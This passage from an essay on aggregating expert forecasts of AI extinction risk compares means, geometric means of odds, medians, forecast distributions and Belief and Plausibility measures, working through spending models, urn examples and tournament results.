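| 4.0% | Geometric mean of odds | 30% |
| 15.2% | Mean of probabilities | 44% |

These spending levels are only illustrative, because Jones's model covers extinction within roughly a decade, while the panel's forecasts run to 2100 and include permanent disempowerment. But the levels implied by the two averages now differ by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 3.8, and both are far above what anyone spends today.

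Someone who gives each of the five experts a one-in-five chance of being right should choose a budget of 44% of GDP. In the model, the expected welfare from any given budget is linear in the risk, so averaging it over the experts is the same as using the mean of their probabilities. The experts' preferred budgets average 30% of GDP, which happens to match the result from the geometric mean of odds. This match doesn't support the geometric mean, because the government should average the expected welfare from each possible budget, not the budgets the experts prefer.

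The recommended budget also depends on how much weight the smallest forecast gets. If the most skeptical expert says one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.27%, and optimal spending in the model drops from 30% of GDP to about 1%. With the mean of probabilities, optimal spending stays at 44%.

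## Would a median or the whole spread of forecasts serve better?

A tiny forecast or a few zeros hardly affect a median. If one expert on the panel of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% changes their answer, the median can move from 5% to anywhere between 1% and 20%, because it can only shift as far as a neighboring forecast. On a large panel, the neighboring forecasts are usually much closer to the median.

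With an odd number of forecasts, the median is also the same whether you use probabilities or log-odds, since converting between them doesn't change the forecasts' order. With an even number, you have to average the two middle forecasts, so you still have to choose between the mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds. If the expert at 5% left the panel, the two middle forecasts would be 1% and 20%. Their mean is 10.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 4.8%.

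Hadshar reports medians for the 2022 tournament, and the forecasts of extinction by AI by the end of 2030 show how far a median can differ from a mean. In the first stage, one superforecaster gave 21.9%. On a panel of 88, a single forecast that high puts the mean at no less than about 0.25%, roughly 2,500 times the superforecasters' final median of 0.0001%.

The median resists outliers because it ignores how far the other forecasts lie from the middle. If the experts at 20% and 50% both switched to 99%, the panel's median would still be 5%, but its mean would rise to 41%. Someone who gives each expert a one-in-five chance of being right couldn't accept 5% in that case, because they would think there was a 40% chance that the risk is 99%.

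Medians for related questions also don't have to fit together. Suppose three experts each give 10% to a different cause of extinction and 0% to the other two. The median for every cause is 0%, but the median for extinction from any cause is 10%. In the tournament, the superforecasters' medians for extinction by AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. (Causes that the tournament didn't ask about separately may explain some of the gap.)

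### When a panel has two camps

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of skeptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of concerned forecasters put it at 25%. The table shows a panel of 21 people who each give one of those two answers.

| Panel | Median | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 skeptics, 10 concerned | 0.1% | 12.0% | 1.6% |
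| 10 skeptics, 11 concerned | 25% | 13.1% | 2.1% |

When one person changes sides, the median rises by a factor of 250 and the other two averages barely change. On a panel like this, the median depends on which camp has more members, which in turn depends on whom the organizers invited and who stayed. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that 51% of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with 19% of its superforecasters. Giving each group its own median, as Hadshar does, at least keeps the relative size of the groups from determining the result.

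A narrow confidence interval around a median can be misleading. The standard error of a median is roughly 1/(2f√n), where n is the number of forecasts and f is how densely they cluster around the middle, so it doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying forecasts are. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the upper end of the 95% interval for the superforecasters' median was only about twice the lower end. That interval is an estimate of the typical superforecaster's answer, and the true risk could easily lie outside it. But if a panel is split into two camps, almost no forecasts are near the middle, so f is close to zero and the interval can stretch from one camp to the other.

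### Ten percent, split three ways

Bates thought that the distribution of forecasts mattered more than any average of it, and compared acting on an average to buying trousers with 1.97 legs. He also gave the example of a new homeowner who hears that faulty wiring creates a 10% risk of fire each year. A builder then explains that the risk is 50% for houses wired by an electrician called Smith and about 1% for all others. The homeowner should first find out who did the wiring, because if it was Smith they should sell the house or replace the wiring, and otherwise they need to do almost nothing.

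A 10% average implies about an 18% chance that Smith wired the house. Suppose a fire would cost $200,000, and rewiring costs $25,000 and cuts the risk to 1%. Looking only one year ahead, an owner who knows nothing more shouldn't rewire, because rewiring would prevent only $18,000 in losses on average. An owner who can first check who wired the house will rewire only if it was Smith, which prevents $98,000 in losses. Being able to check is therefore worth about $13,000, since it gives an 18% chance of saving $73,000 after the cost of rewiring. If every house had a risk of exactly 10%, checking would be worth nothing.

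But the spread helps only an owner who can check the forecasts before acting. One of Bates's readers objected that probabilities of probabilities reduce to a single probability, which is correct for anyone who has to bet today. In the reader's example, there is a 40% chance that a candidate's probability of winning is 70% and a 60% chance that it is 45%, so the overall probability of winning is 55%.

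Ross Rheingans-Yoo agreed that distributions are useful, but pointed out that the same risk can be split into many different ones. In his example, randomly selecting an urn and then randomly drawing a ball from it gives a 10% chance overall of a dangerous ball. The table adds a calculation of how far that 10% falls if someone halves either the odds of a dangerous ball in whichever urn is selected or the odds of selecting the worse urn.

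| Possible urns | Halve the odds of a dangerous ball | Halve the odds of the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a 9.9% urn, 50% chance of a 10.1% urn | 4.7 points | 0.03 points |
| 50% chance of a 1% urn, 50% chance of a 19% urn | 4.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 90% chance of a 0.1% urn, 10% chance of a 99.1% urn | 0.13 points | 4.7 points |

The last split is the best of the three for someone who can affect the first stage, but it looks hopeless to someone who can affect only the second, because the urn has almost determined the outcome by then. So we can use a distribution to judge the value of reducing a risk only if we know what it is a distribution over and whether anyone can change that.

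A survey doesn't usually reveal whether experts disagree about a fixed fact or about something people can change. Rheingans-Yoo imagined that a quarter of experts are almost certain that safe AGI is no harder to build than unsafe AGI, and three-quarters are almost certain that it is much harder. The answer might be a fixed fact about the technology, in which case nobody can change the odds. Or it might depend on who builds AGI, because well-funded developers could afford a safety team and many smaller ones couldn't. In that case, work on restricting access could be very valuable. So the fact that about a third of Bates's synthetic forecasts were below 1% doesn't show that work on AI risk is probably wasted.

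Bates's distribution also leaves out disagreement about the model itself. Another reader argued that a chain in which every step must happen lowers the result, and that a model with many separate routes to catastrophe would raise it. The reader suggested weighting several models and averaging their results. Bates accepted that the model's structure was a further source of uncertainty and that it would need its own essay.

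### One number, and how far it might move

Toby Ord and Jaime Sevilla disagreed about whether to pool forecasts at all before making a decision. Ord thought that any single average throws away information that some decisions need. Ideally, he thought, one would keep all the estimates, perhaps fill in the values between them, and use them to calculate the expected value of each option. He conceded that this was too general to offer much guidance.

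Sevilla wanted a single probability, but he too felt he would be more nervous about a decision if the forecasters disagreed widely. He explained this feeling by saying that the spread indicates how much new information would move the pooled figure. The spread matters when someone can wait or pay for more research. When no more information is available, or none that could change the decision, he would act on the single number.

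A reader replied that wide disagreement isn't always a sign of weak evidence. Suppose a senior government official gives a 90% chance that the government will adopt an unusual policy, and nine outsiders give 1%. The mean is about 10%, but we should think the policy much more likely than if all ten had said 10%, because the official probably knows something the outsiders don't. Sevilla accepted the point and was no longer sure how to formalize his idea.

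Researchers can ask forecasters directly how much a piece of news would change their estimates. In a follow-up survey after the tournament, forecasters estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The median was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts, compared with 0.225% and 2% for extinction by AI without that assumption. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause. Still, it suggests that both groups' estimates could rise several-fold on news that might come long before 2100, which readers couldn't tell from the original medians alone.

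The spread also determines how quickly an estimate should fall as safe years go by. If the 10% in the urn example were a yearly risk, with the same urn every year, then after ten safe years the estimate would still be 10% for the first split, but 3.1% for the second and 0.1% for the third.

For AI, though, decades of waiting will settle very little. The median superforecaster gave extinction by AI a 0.03% chance by 2050, and the median AI expert gave it 1.1%. If humanity survives to 2050, someone who trusts the two figures equally today should then put 50.3% of their trust in the superforecasters. The update is tiny because both groups were nearly certain that people would survive that long. Other short-run evidence may not help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the forecasters who were most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators.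 Research meant to narrow the spread has to look for questions on which the camps expect different answers.

### Belief, plausibility and the unknown

Lohn would rather not rely on a probability at all. In his view, probability suits randomness better than ignorance, and our uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three, the chance of rolling a star might be 1/3. But you have evidence for a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one. Lohn calls the first figure, 1/6, Belief and the second, 4/6, Plausibility.

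For AI risk, he suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers and the remaining ignorance add up to 1. Belief is the strength of the evidence for the catastrophe, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
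|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |
| 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The first two rows give the same probability but describe very different states of knowledge. The last two could represent a concerned expert and a skeptic. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 although they see equally little evidence for a catastrophe, so they should be arguing about the evidence against it. An ordinary survey of p(doom) can't show that this is the source of their disagreement.

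However, the probabilities in the table depend on how one treats ignorance. Lohn calculates each probability as the evidence for divided by the total evidence for and against, which leaves ignorance out. A footnote describes ignorance as equivalent to a 50% prior, but splitting it equally between the two outcomes would raise the second row's probability to almost 50%.

Using Belief and Plausibility also leaves the problem of how to pool experts. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the result depends on how the conflict between the experts is treated. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales, which gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, the same as multiplying the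 experts' odds from a starting point of 50%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. For experts who have seen the same evidence, Lohn recommends a form of logarithmic pooling. He admits that it is an important shortcoming to have several rules that give such different results.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) doubts that even a range is possible. He distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are unknown or undefined. His example is a model in which any one of four safeguards would save humanity: a technical limit on AI, a ban on research, AI with harmless goals, or reliable ways to detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 6.25%.

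There may also be safeguards that nobody has thought of. Treating them as a fifth layer with a 50% chance of failing halves the result to 3.1%. If that layer contains four safeguards, each with a 50% chance of failing, the result is 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we probably can't put a number or a range on doom, only a figure that depends on our assumptions about the unknown safeguards. This applies to a median or a full distribution of forecasts as much as to a mean. But the wide range comes from assigning 50% to safeguards we know nothing about, and someone who doubts that four of them would each work half the time has a reason to narrow it.

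The usual reply to both authors is that people still have to act, and that a choice implies some weighting of the possibilities. The program from the previous section costs $10,000 per person and breaks even at a risk of 10%. A government that knows only that Belief is 0.05% and Plausibility is 99.85% must still decide whether to fund it. If it decides on costs and benefits alone, funding the program means treating the risk as at least 10%, and declining means treating it as at most 10%. Always preparing for the worst case also weights the possibilities, by putting all the weight at one end of the range.

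Mennen showed that people who decline to bet either way on an event can still have a single probability for it. Suppose they would bet on the event only at prices below 2% and against it only at prices above 50%. If they suspect that anyone offering a bet knows something they don't, and that this knowledge is equally likely to move them to 2% or to 50%, their probability now is 26%. In any case, a government can't avoid betting on AI, because declining to fund a program leaves the risk unchanged.
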